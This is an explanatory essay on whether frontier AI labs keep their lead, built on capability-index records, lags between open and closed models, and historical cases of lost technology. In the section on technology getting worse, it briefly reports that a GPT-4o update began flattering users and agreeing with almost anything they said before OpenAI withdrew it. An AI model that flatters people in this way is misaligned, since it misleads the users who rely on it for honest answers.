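# Whether a Leading AI Lab's Lead Lasts

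## What a lead is, and the argument that it cannot last

A frontier AI lab is a company or research group that trains large artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, counted only five labs at the front in computing power in late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. At any given time some lab has the best model, and many people assume it will soon lose its place because technology always advances and rivals can always spend more. Others believe that a lead in AI is self-reinforcing, so a lab far enough in front stays there. Whether a lead lasts affects what a lab is worth to investors, and whether a lab or a country could slow down for safety's sake without falling behind.

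### What a frontier lab does, and what it pays for

The models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A lab trains a model by running text and other data through it and nudging the parameters until its outputs improve. The model's *training compute* is the number of arithmetic steps this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People also use "compute" more loosely to mean chips, data centres and electricity. Running a finished model for customers is called inference, and it uses chips that the lab could otherwise use for research.

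*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the work a lab does before the training run that produces a named product. The lab runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data, tests which ideas work and trains whole models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs behind its released models. The share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese labs. Most of the research money therefore goes on finding out what works, and a competitor may be able to learn that for less.

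Compute is the largest expense overall. Working from press reports of Anthropic's projections, Epoch AI divides the company's 2025 expenses of roughly $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Spending has grown quickly since. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter alone. That is more than the company spent in the whole first half of 2026, which was about $17 billion based on the revenue and loss figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Research and development made up $9.74 billion of the first-half total, according to R&D World. Anthropic has also signed commitments worth about $895 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure,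 in the words of the securities filing that Rijo quotes. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Gap, lag, catch-up and overtaking

The *frontier* is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. Labs sometimes hold models back, so the *public frontier*, which counts only released models, can be lower. The *leader* is the lab whose best model is at the frontier, and a *follower* is any lab whose best model is below it.

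Measuring the gap in capability between two labs requires a common scale. The most common one here is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method, which comes from the theory of exams. It assigns each model a single capability score, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from slightly weaker ones. The method fits all these values together so that they best predict the observed results.

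With a scale in hand, one can describe a lead in several ways that everyday talk runs together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two rival AI programs, separates the first three of these:

- The *capability gap* is the difference between the leader's score and the follower's at one date.
- The *calendar lag* is the time since the frontier stood where the follower stands now.
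- The *catch-up time* is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.
- *Overtaking* is the follower passing the leader, wherever the leader has got to by then.

An invented example shows how these measures can differ. Suppose the leader scores 160 today and gains 2 points a month, and a follower scores 150. The capability gap is 10 points. The leader was at 150 five months ago, so the calendar lag is five months. The catch-up time depends on how fast the follower improves, and so does whether the gap grows or shrinks if the leader keeps improving.

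| Follower's gain per month | Catch-up time | Gap after ten months | Calendar lag after ten months | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 months | 20 points | 10 months | never |
| 2 points | 5 months | 10 points | 5 months | never |
| 3 points | 3.3 months | 0 | 0 | just after month 10 |

The follower that gains 1 point a month takes ten months to reach 160, the score that put the leader ahead, but by then it is twice as far behind as when it started.

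Real estimates diverge in the same way. When the Chinese lab Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, scaling01 estimated its calendar lag behind the best American models at about five months. But on trend, Chinese models would not reach the estimated score of Mythos Preview, a stronger model Anthropic launched in April, until March 2027. That is eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch and nearly eight after Kimi K3's. A five-month calendar lag therefore does not mean that Chinese models will reach parity in five months.

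A few more terms concern how a follower gains capability. *Algorithmic progress* is any improvement in method or data that gives the same capability for less compute. *Diffusion* is the spread of a leader's knowledge to followers by any route, such as published papers, staff who change jobs, or guesses based on how a product behaves. *Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a particularly direct route. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, so other labs can build on it immediately.

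Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete. In its author's view, such a lab could pass the frontier only by innovating faster than the richer labs. Replicating their methods and training on their models' outputs mainly help a lab catch up, though getting close may make it easier to then pass the frontier.

Diffusion also makes catching up take longer than the follower's lag suggests, because a follower that relies partly on the leader's discoveries slows down once the leader stops making them. In Gan's main worked example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

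### The argument in steps

The belief that no lead can last usually comes as a remark and not as an argument. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI technology always advances.
2. The leader's rivals have plenty of money, or can raise it.
3. Money yields better models.
4. Therefore a rival will overtake the leader.

Even if the first three steps hold without exception, so that technology advances every month, every rival is rich, and every dollar buys some capability, a follower may never catch up. The followers in the table that gain 1 and 2 points a month both fit that description, but the first falls further behind forever and the second never gets any closer. The conclusion needs another premise, that at least one rival will improve *faster than the leader* for long enough to close the gap. Steps 1 to 3 don't establish this because they apply to the leader too, which also works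 in a field that advances, raises money, and turns that money into models. Epoch AI makes the same point about compute in *Keeping up with the GPTs*: if a trick helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays a tenfold gap.

One might answer that diffusion rescues the argument, since followers get the leader's discoveries for little and the leader gets nothing comparable back. Gan's model has a precise answer. Let the leader advance at a steady speed *v*, let the follower's own research advance at speed *a*, and let diffusion close a fraction *d* of the capability gap *G* each month. The gap then changes at the rate

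*v* − *a* − *dG*

and drifts towards a resting level of (*v* − *a*)/*d*. If the leader is at least as fast as the follower's own research, that level is zero or more and the follower never passes. If the leader is slower, the follower passes it in finite time, provided that both keep going and the race has no finishing line in between.

With numbers like those above, the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower's own research adds 1, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap's resting level is then 10 points, because at that distance diffusion adds 1 point a month and the follower keeps pace with the leader. Diffusion of this kind adds less as the gap narrows, so it cannot by itself put a follower ahead. (If this leader halted, the follower would need about seven months to draw level, although its calendar lag is five.) The model leaves out a good deal, such as a follower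 that makes a sudden gain by combining the leader's ideas with a better one of its own. But that gain would count as the follower's own research, which has to be fast for the follower to pass the leader.

Followers have also improved without overtaking the leader. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have improved throughout but trailed by seven months on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.6 in December 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 the following May, a gain of about 6.6 points. Between December and April, OpenAI also gained about 6.6 points, going from 154.7 with GPT-5.2 Pro to 161.3 with GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's scores have error margins of several points each, so the close match is partly luck. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, similarly notes that every four to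 six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that open models are closer than ever to the best closed ones.

Step 4 could still be true, even though the argument for it is invalid. Single models do lose the top spot quickly, after a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But a model's lead is different from a lab's, because a lab that replaces its own best model stays ahead. Nicolas (2026) uses this distinction in *The moat is moot* to defend the big labs, arguing that by the time open models match a frontier model, its maker has shipped the next one.

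Staggered releases also make a lead harder to measure. If a lab gains 2 points a month internally but releases a model only every six months, its public score stays flat for six months and then jumps by 12. A rival that is always 5 points behind internally could release a model five months after the first lab's last release, lead publicly by 5 points, and lose that lead a month later, without ever having had the more capable model internally.

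### Why a bad argument for overtaking is not a good one for staying ahead

Refuting one of the premises removes a reason to expect the leader to lose its lead, but it doesn't show that the lead will last. In some cases, the premise being false would even hurt the leader. If the technology reached a limit, followers below it would still have room to improve and would catch up. If money did not yield better models, the leader's larger budget would not protect it, and a small group with a good idea could win. If rivals could not raise the money, they might still pick up the leader's methods at low cost, or the leader might lose its position through bad bets.

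A leader loses its place if even one rival overtakes it, so its lead lasts only if every rival fails, including labs that do not exist yet. A case for durability therefore needs a mechanism that keeps the leader moving at least as fast as everyone else. RAND, an American research organisation, has built an economic model to study when one such mechanism, economic feedback, turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on a rival. The model tracks the gaps between two competing economies in the quality of their technology, how intensively they deploy it, and their hardware.

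### Two claims from 2023

Both sides of the dispute found memorable statements in the spring of 2023, within a few weeks of each other.

The better-known one is a Google memo. Fortune (2023) names its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who circulated it inside the company in early April. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked text on 4 May in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that the firm disagreed with it. The investor Warren Buffett uses "moat" to mean a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

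Sernau claimed that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while open-source developers overtook both. The parameters of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, had leaked in early March. Within weeks, outsiders had adapted it to follow instructions, shrunk it to run on a laptop, and matched much of what the big labs offered. Much of this relied on low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a finished model by training a small add-on instead of the whole network. Each update cost around $100, and developers could stack them. Sernau cited Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley. More than half the time, users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Google's models still had a slight edge in quality, Sernau wrote, but "the gap is closing astonishingly quickly".

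Sernau argued that secrecy would not help, because researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them. Larger models would not help either, because people who could iterate in a day on small models would outpace those who retrained giant ones. Sernau expected open alternatives to overtake OpenAI eventually unless it changed its stance, and urged Google to publish some small models and work with the open community. The memo reaches the same conclusion as the four-step argument but for a different reason, which is that the work had become cheap enough that challengers did not need to outspend anyone.

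The opposite claim comes from a pitch deck that Anthropic, then a two-year-old start-up, prepared for investors. TechCrunch obtained the deck and reported on it in April 2023. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), which summarised that report, Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model provisionally named Claude-Next, which would be ten times more powerful than any that then existed. It estimated that training would take 10^25 FLOP, on tens of thousands of chips. The company wrote that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

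The passages that AIwire reproduces do not explain why, beyond describing the planned model as a step towards "AI self-teaching". According to the newsletter benn, such predictions usually rest on the idea that the smartest model helps its developers improve it faster than the second-smartest can improve, so a small gap grows until nobody can close it. The writer then suggests that this may be backwards, and that the AI race is more like a bicycle race, where the rider in front faces the most wind resistance.

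The memo and the deck only partly contradict each other. Sernau was writing about ordinary developers building on a leaked model in 2023, and about whether customers would pay for a restricted product when a free one was nearly as good. Anthropic was forecasting what would happen after a particular generation of very expensive models, two or three years later. Anthropic also wrote "companies", in the plural, and several labs could pull away from everyone else while still overtaking one another.

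## Who has led since 2023, and how far behind the others have been

Epoch AI has reconstructed which model led its index on each day since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The same scores show which lab was ahead and how far behind the others were. Many of the gaps are small, so these results depend on how precisely the index can distinguish between models.

### How the index turns test results into one number

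Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If a model has capability *C*, and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope *α*, the model's expected score on that benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Models far above a benchmark's difficulty nearly all get full marks, and models far below it nearly all get none, so the benchmark hardly separates them. For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

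Epoch AI estimates the index from benchmark results alone, without using a model's release date, maker or training compute. It draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given those results. A model's ECI is the average of its draws, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The interval is wide if a model has few results or if its results are inconsistent. It accounts for noise in the tests but not for labs training their models to do well on them, which Epoch AI lists as a weakness of the index.

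The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its distance from them. For models well above 150, part of the uncertainty comes from the rescaling and is shared by all of them, so two leaders' intervals can overlap heavily even when their order is fairly certain.

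A ten-point gap is meant to represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scores to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

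### Turnover of models and turnover of labs

In July 2026 Epoch AI published a record of leading models. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Seventeen models, including Claude 3 Opus, held the lead after GPT-4 up to June 2026.

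GPT-4 led for almost a year partly because progress was slow. Claude 3 Opus then passed it by only about one point, 126.9 to 125.8, so no rival had released a clearly better model in that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, and dates the change to April 2024. OpenAI also built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

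The record may also overstate how long GPT-4 itself led, because Epoch AI's table has no score for the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023. If that version was better than GPT-4, GPT-4 led for about eight months, although OpenAI still led for nearly twelve.

The median stay of about seven weeks is a figure for single models. To see how long *labs* have led, one can take the scores in Epoch AI's table and merge each lab's consecutive leaders into one spell:

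| Lab in front | From | Days | Models that led |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
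| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 187 by 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

Sixteen models follow GPT-4 in this list, and in eight cases OpenAI was replacing its own model. (Epoch AI counts seventeen, perhaps because on several days two models beat the old record at once.) The lead passed between labs about half as often as it passed between models, though The Decoder reported that it had "changed hands 17 times".

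OpenAI led on 86% of the days up to 16 June 2026, the date of the newest model with a score. Anthropic led on 10% and Google on 4%. The table shows that OpenAI led on 403 of the 426 days after o3 came out in April 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on the other 23.

As is commonly believed, leading models and leading labs both soon lose their place. The labs' completed spells in the lead after GPT-4's have a median of 72 days, compared with seven weeks for a model. OpenAI has been overtaken four times since 2023, but it regained the lead each time and has been in front on most days. Each rival led with a single model and lost the top spot before releasing a better one.

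### How small differences decide the record

OpenAI's long run depends on some very narrow margins. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, with an estimated score of 155.85, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated score of 155.55. If those estimates had been reversed, Anthropic would have led for 28 days, until GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March.

A few months later the estimates did switch. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Epoch AI announced that the model had set a new record. ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and said Anthropic was on top for the first time since 2024. In the table behind the July finding, Fable 5 is still at 161.00 but GPT-5.5 Pro has moved up to 161.29, so the record no longer shows Anthropic's lead, even though neither company released anything in between.

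This can happen because Epoch AI fits all the scores together. A new benchmark, or a new result on an old one, changes the estimated difficulties and slopes, which in turn changes the scores of models that nobody has retested. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported on 8 July that seven newly added benchmarks now feed into the index. These may have changed GPT-5.5 Pro's score, although Epoch AI does not attribute the change to any one cause.

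The two models are effectively level. In the July table, their 90% intervals run from 158.2 to 169.2 and from 158.4 to 170.3. A difference of 0.29 points corresponds to at most one and a half percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and about half a percentage point on one like WeirdML. Epoch AI acknowledges that it counts any increase in the estimate as a change at the top, and expects that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

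Some changes of leader were much clearer. In September 2024 o1-mini beat the previous leader by 6.6 points, and three months later o1 beat o1-mini by another 6.2. No later leader in the July table beat its predecessor by more than 3.4 points. If we ignore the narrow changes, fewer models have led, and they have led for longer.

### September to December 2026

The lead has changed several times since that table. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and the newsletter Latent Space (2026) covered it in its issue for 2 and 3 September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the number of days since Fable 5.1's release, which puts the release on 1 September, so on these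 scores Anthropic held the lead for a day or two.

GPT-6 Astra then led for a little over two months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later the Epoch Brief gave it 174, with GPT-6 Astra at 169. That five-point margin over the previous leader is the largest since o1. But GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 since Lee's report, most likely through another re-estimation. Part of the 13-point difference between Fable 5's 161 in the July table and Fable 5.2's 174 may therefore come from a shift in the scale rather than from five months of progress.

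Judging by release dates alone, Anthropic's unusually large lead lasted about eight days. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI placed roughly level with Fable 5.2. No lab trains a model of that size from scratch in a week, so OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly finished when Anthropic published its record. Anthropic's lead in what the two companies had actually built may therefore have been much smaller, or nonexistent.

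Other scales rank the same models differently. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on SemiAnalysis's benchmark, which has 206 tasks in eleven fields such as chip design, law and biology. Each scale weights different skills, so when two models are this close, which one leads depends on the weighting.

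The labs have different strengths, and these differences can outlast a change of leader. Lee also breaks the ECI down by field. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so the overall leader was behind in the field that many customers pay for. Kan and colleagues describe its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the winner on GDPx but bad at software engineering. Raman, Fang and Chen, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, similarly found that models crowd together at the top of leaderboards while differences in what they are good at persist. A customer who needs one skill may therefore see a stable leader even when the lead on an overall index changes every few weeks.

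A high rank also doesn't show how useful a model is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two leaders and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How far back the followers are

The leaders all keep their best models closed, and most measurements of the followers cover open-weight models. In recent years the best open-weight models have usually been Chinese.

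Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculates the lag at release for each major open-weight model. This is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

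Similar lags can correspond to very different gaps in capability. The 14 points that separate Ergo from Kimi K3.1 Pro correspond to a lag of 84 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days is only slightly longer, but it was 31 points behind Fable 5.2, which led with 368. The leaders' scores rose far more in the autumn than in the summer, and a lag measured in days does not reflect that.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the leading models, slightly more than in October 2025, and six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tests. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over China at about seven months, in line with Epoch AI's long-run average for Chinese models. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the seven months cover Chinese models of every kind, while Epoch AI's shorter estimate covers open-weight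 models from any country, including those Meta released in 2023 and 2024, when it was close to the front.

Raschka's look-back also works on the ECI scores from Epoch AI's July table. Each of these eight models set a new high for open weights when it came out:

| Open-weight model | Weights public | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 days |
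| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.0 | o1-preview | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 days |
| Qwen3-235B, July version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 145.0 | o3 | 100 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.4 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
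| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days |

The eight lags average about four months, but the first four are all under four months and the last four are all at least five months.

### Why the measurements disagree

SemiAnalysis reaches the opposite conclusion about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era, they chose about four benchmarks that people cared about at the time, ran most of the tests themselves, and set the best result to 100. Then they measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model.

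In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the agent era it took 4.8 months, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. With the first era included, Cloutier and colleagues find that the time halves from one era to the next. They explain the pattern as a cycle in which one lab makes a research advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap.

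Three eras are few data points for a claim that the catch-up time halves with each era, and the last figure depends on which model the count starts from. Cloutier and colleagues start with Opus 4.5 because most experts they know of date the agent era from it, but it was not the best closed model of its time. It scored 149.6 on the ECI, while Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.4 six days earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat it on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up took six months, ending with GLM-5.2. That is still shorter than 8.5 months, but well over half of it.

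Their measure also has a fixed target, the first model of each era. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models. Together they released one every 51 days on average in the agent era. Followers can reach the first model of each era sooner and still be just as far behind the newest one, so the halving and the longer ECI lags can both be correct.

Even for the same version of a model on the same day, the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 scores between o1-preview and o1, which makes it 34 days late. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days, the time since o1-preview's release. On SemiAnalysis's tests, R1 was 12.1 points behind when the reasoning era began, and an update four months later closed that gap.

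Estimates for Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, vary more. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release and scaling01 puts it about five months behind, while on SemiAnalysis's composite it may be ahead of Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They point out that labs can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on exercises that closely imitate the benchmark. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others, so public benchmarks may understate how far behind those models are.

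The scatter also has an arithmetical cause, because the frontier moves in jumps and a tiny difference in score can shift a lag by weeks. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.99 on the ECI and GPT-4o scores 128.78, so Llama is matched with the next closed model up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lag is 33 days. If Llama had scored 0.21 lower, it would have been matched with GPT-4o and its lag would have been 71 days, the figure Raschka's index gives. Neither lag is precise enough to support a trend on its own.

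People have still drawn trends from such numbers. An extrapolation from June 2026 put the complete closing of the gap between open-weight and closed models at 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, and no open-weight model was close to Fable 5.2, the best closed model.

The evidence puts the best open-weight models roughly two to seven months behind the best public ones, with no reliable sign that the gap is closing. It also counts against Luke Sernau's expectation in the 2023 Google memo that open alternatives would overtake OpenAI. Followers have repeatedly passed OpenAI's former leading models, but no open-weight model has yet passed OpenAI's newest on the ECI.

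### What unreleased models hide

All of these measurements use models that outsiders can test. Labs finish models before they release them, and the wait can be longer than the lags above. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. No rival released a better model until 570 days after that training ended, although Anthropic presumably also had Claude 3 Opus for a while before releasing it.

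Such delays could distort the comparison between leaders and followers. If Anthropic and OpenAI spend longer on safety tests than Moonshot or Z.ai do, followers look closer than they are. Cloutier and colleagues consider this objection to their halving trend and reply that leaders also delayed earlier releases. If Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model on which Fable 5 is based, in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days to release Fable 5, about half as long as OpenAI waited with GPT-4. Growing delays therefore do not explain why catch-up times have fallen. But 114 days is still longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's measured lag, so the gap between the leaders' in-house models and the followers' published ones could be about double the public figure.

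Some models are never fully released to the public. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. It did not release the less restricted version, Mythos 5, to the public, and according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could not evaluate it. Epoch AI's July table lists an early version of Mythos Preview but has no score for it. The index therefore shows only that OpenAI led among publicly available models until June 2026. Anthropic may have had the more capable model for part of that time.

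Even the public version's score is hard to interpret. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, the model may refuse, or an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get, which give different scores. Since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were less than a point apart on the ECI, a choice like this could reverse their order.

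A lab can also suspend access to a model after releasing it, as Anthropic did with both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before later restoring access. Epoch AI's record runs from one release date to the next, so it still counts a model as released while nobody can use it.

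## Whether technology always advances

The four-step argument for overtaking starts from the claim that AI technology always advances. People who deny this can mean different things. Know-how can disappear, so that nobody can make what an earlier generation made. Owners can give up a capability they still know how to build. A field can keep improving while each advance costs more than the last. A developer can replace a product with a worse one. The effect of each on a lab's lead depends on whether it happens to the whole field, the leader or a follower.

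### Lost, abandoned, costlier, worse

In an interview at the TED conference in April 2017, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, made a well-known argument that technology does not always advance. According to Entrepreneur's *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk’s ‘Boring’ TED Talk*, he said that people "are mistaken when they think that technology just automatically improves", and that it improves only if many people work very hard at it. His main example was human spaceflight. The United States could send people to the Moon in 1969, the Space Shuttle took them only to low Earth orbit, and after the Shuttle retired the country could not launch anyone. He added that the Egyptians forgot how to build pyramids and the Romans forgot how to build aqueducts. He had used the same examples in a September 2016 interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*.

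In the ancient examples, people lost knowledge, but the United States chose to stop flying its Moon rockets and the Shuttle. SpaceX began carrying astronauts to orbit in 2020. In none of the examples did a technology decline while thousands of well-paid people were trying to improve it, as they are in AI.

A better-documented case of lost knowledge is Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, an American submarine-launched nuclear warhead. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the case in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then shut the production facilities and dismantled all but a small pilot plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set out to refurbish the warheads in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. NNSA considered a substitute material but dropped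 the idea, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. The new plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches. The first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008. Fogbank cost NNSA an extra $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on stand-by.

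According to a Los Alamos article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. The original makers had not known, and the records did not show, that a later production step depended on an impurity left by the original purification method. The new method removed more of the impurity and so made worse Fogbank. Once investigators understood this, the team added the impurity on purpose. This restored the lost ability to make Fogbank, and NNSA called the new material "as good as, if not better than, the original product" in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

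Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flight when they retired Concorde. British Airways and Air France began flying it in 1976. It cruised at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the time of an ordinary jet. Only 14 entered airline service, and both airlines retired theirs in 2003 because fuel and maintenance cost too much for the number of tickets they could sell. Engineers still knew how to build such an aircraft, but nobody could operate one profitably, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since.

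Computer chips have kept improving, but only with a growing number of researchers. For half a century the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that this rate of improvement now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In drug research, spending did not rise fast enough to make up for declining productivity. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950.

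A new version of an AI model can be worse than the old one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had started to flatter users and agree with almost anything they told it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both given good results.

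### What can go backwards in AI

The AI field as a whole is unlikely to lose its know-how, because several labs can build models close to the best and they train new ones continually. With Fogbank, a single agency held the knowledge, and production had stopped for more than a decade. A finished AI model is also a file, so it will work as well in ten years as it does today, even if everyone who trained it has retired. A single lab is more likely to lose know-how. If the people who ran its experiments leave, their notes may omit something that mattered, as the Fogbank records did.

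The field could give up a capability only if every lab that has it agreed or governments forced them to. A single lab can give one up overnight, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to Fable 5.

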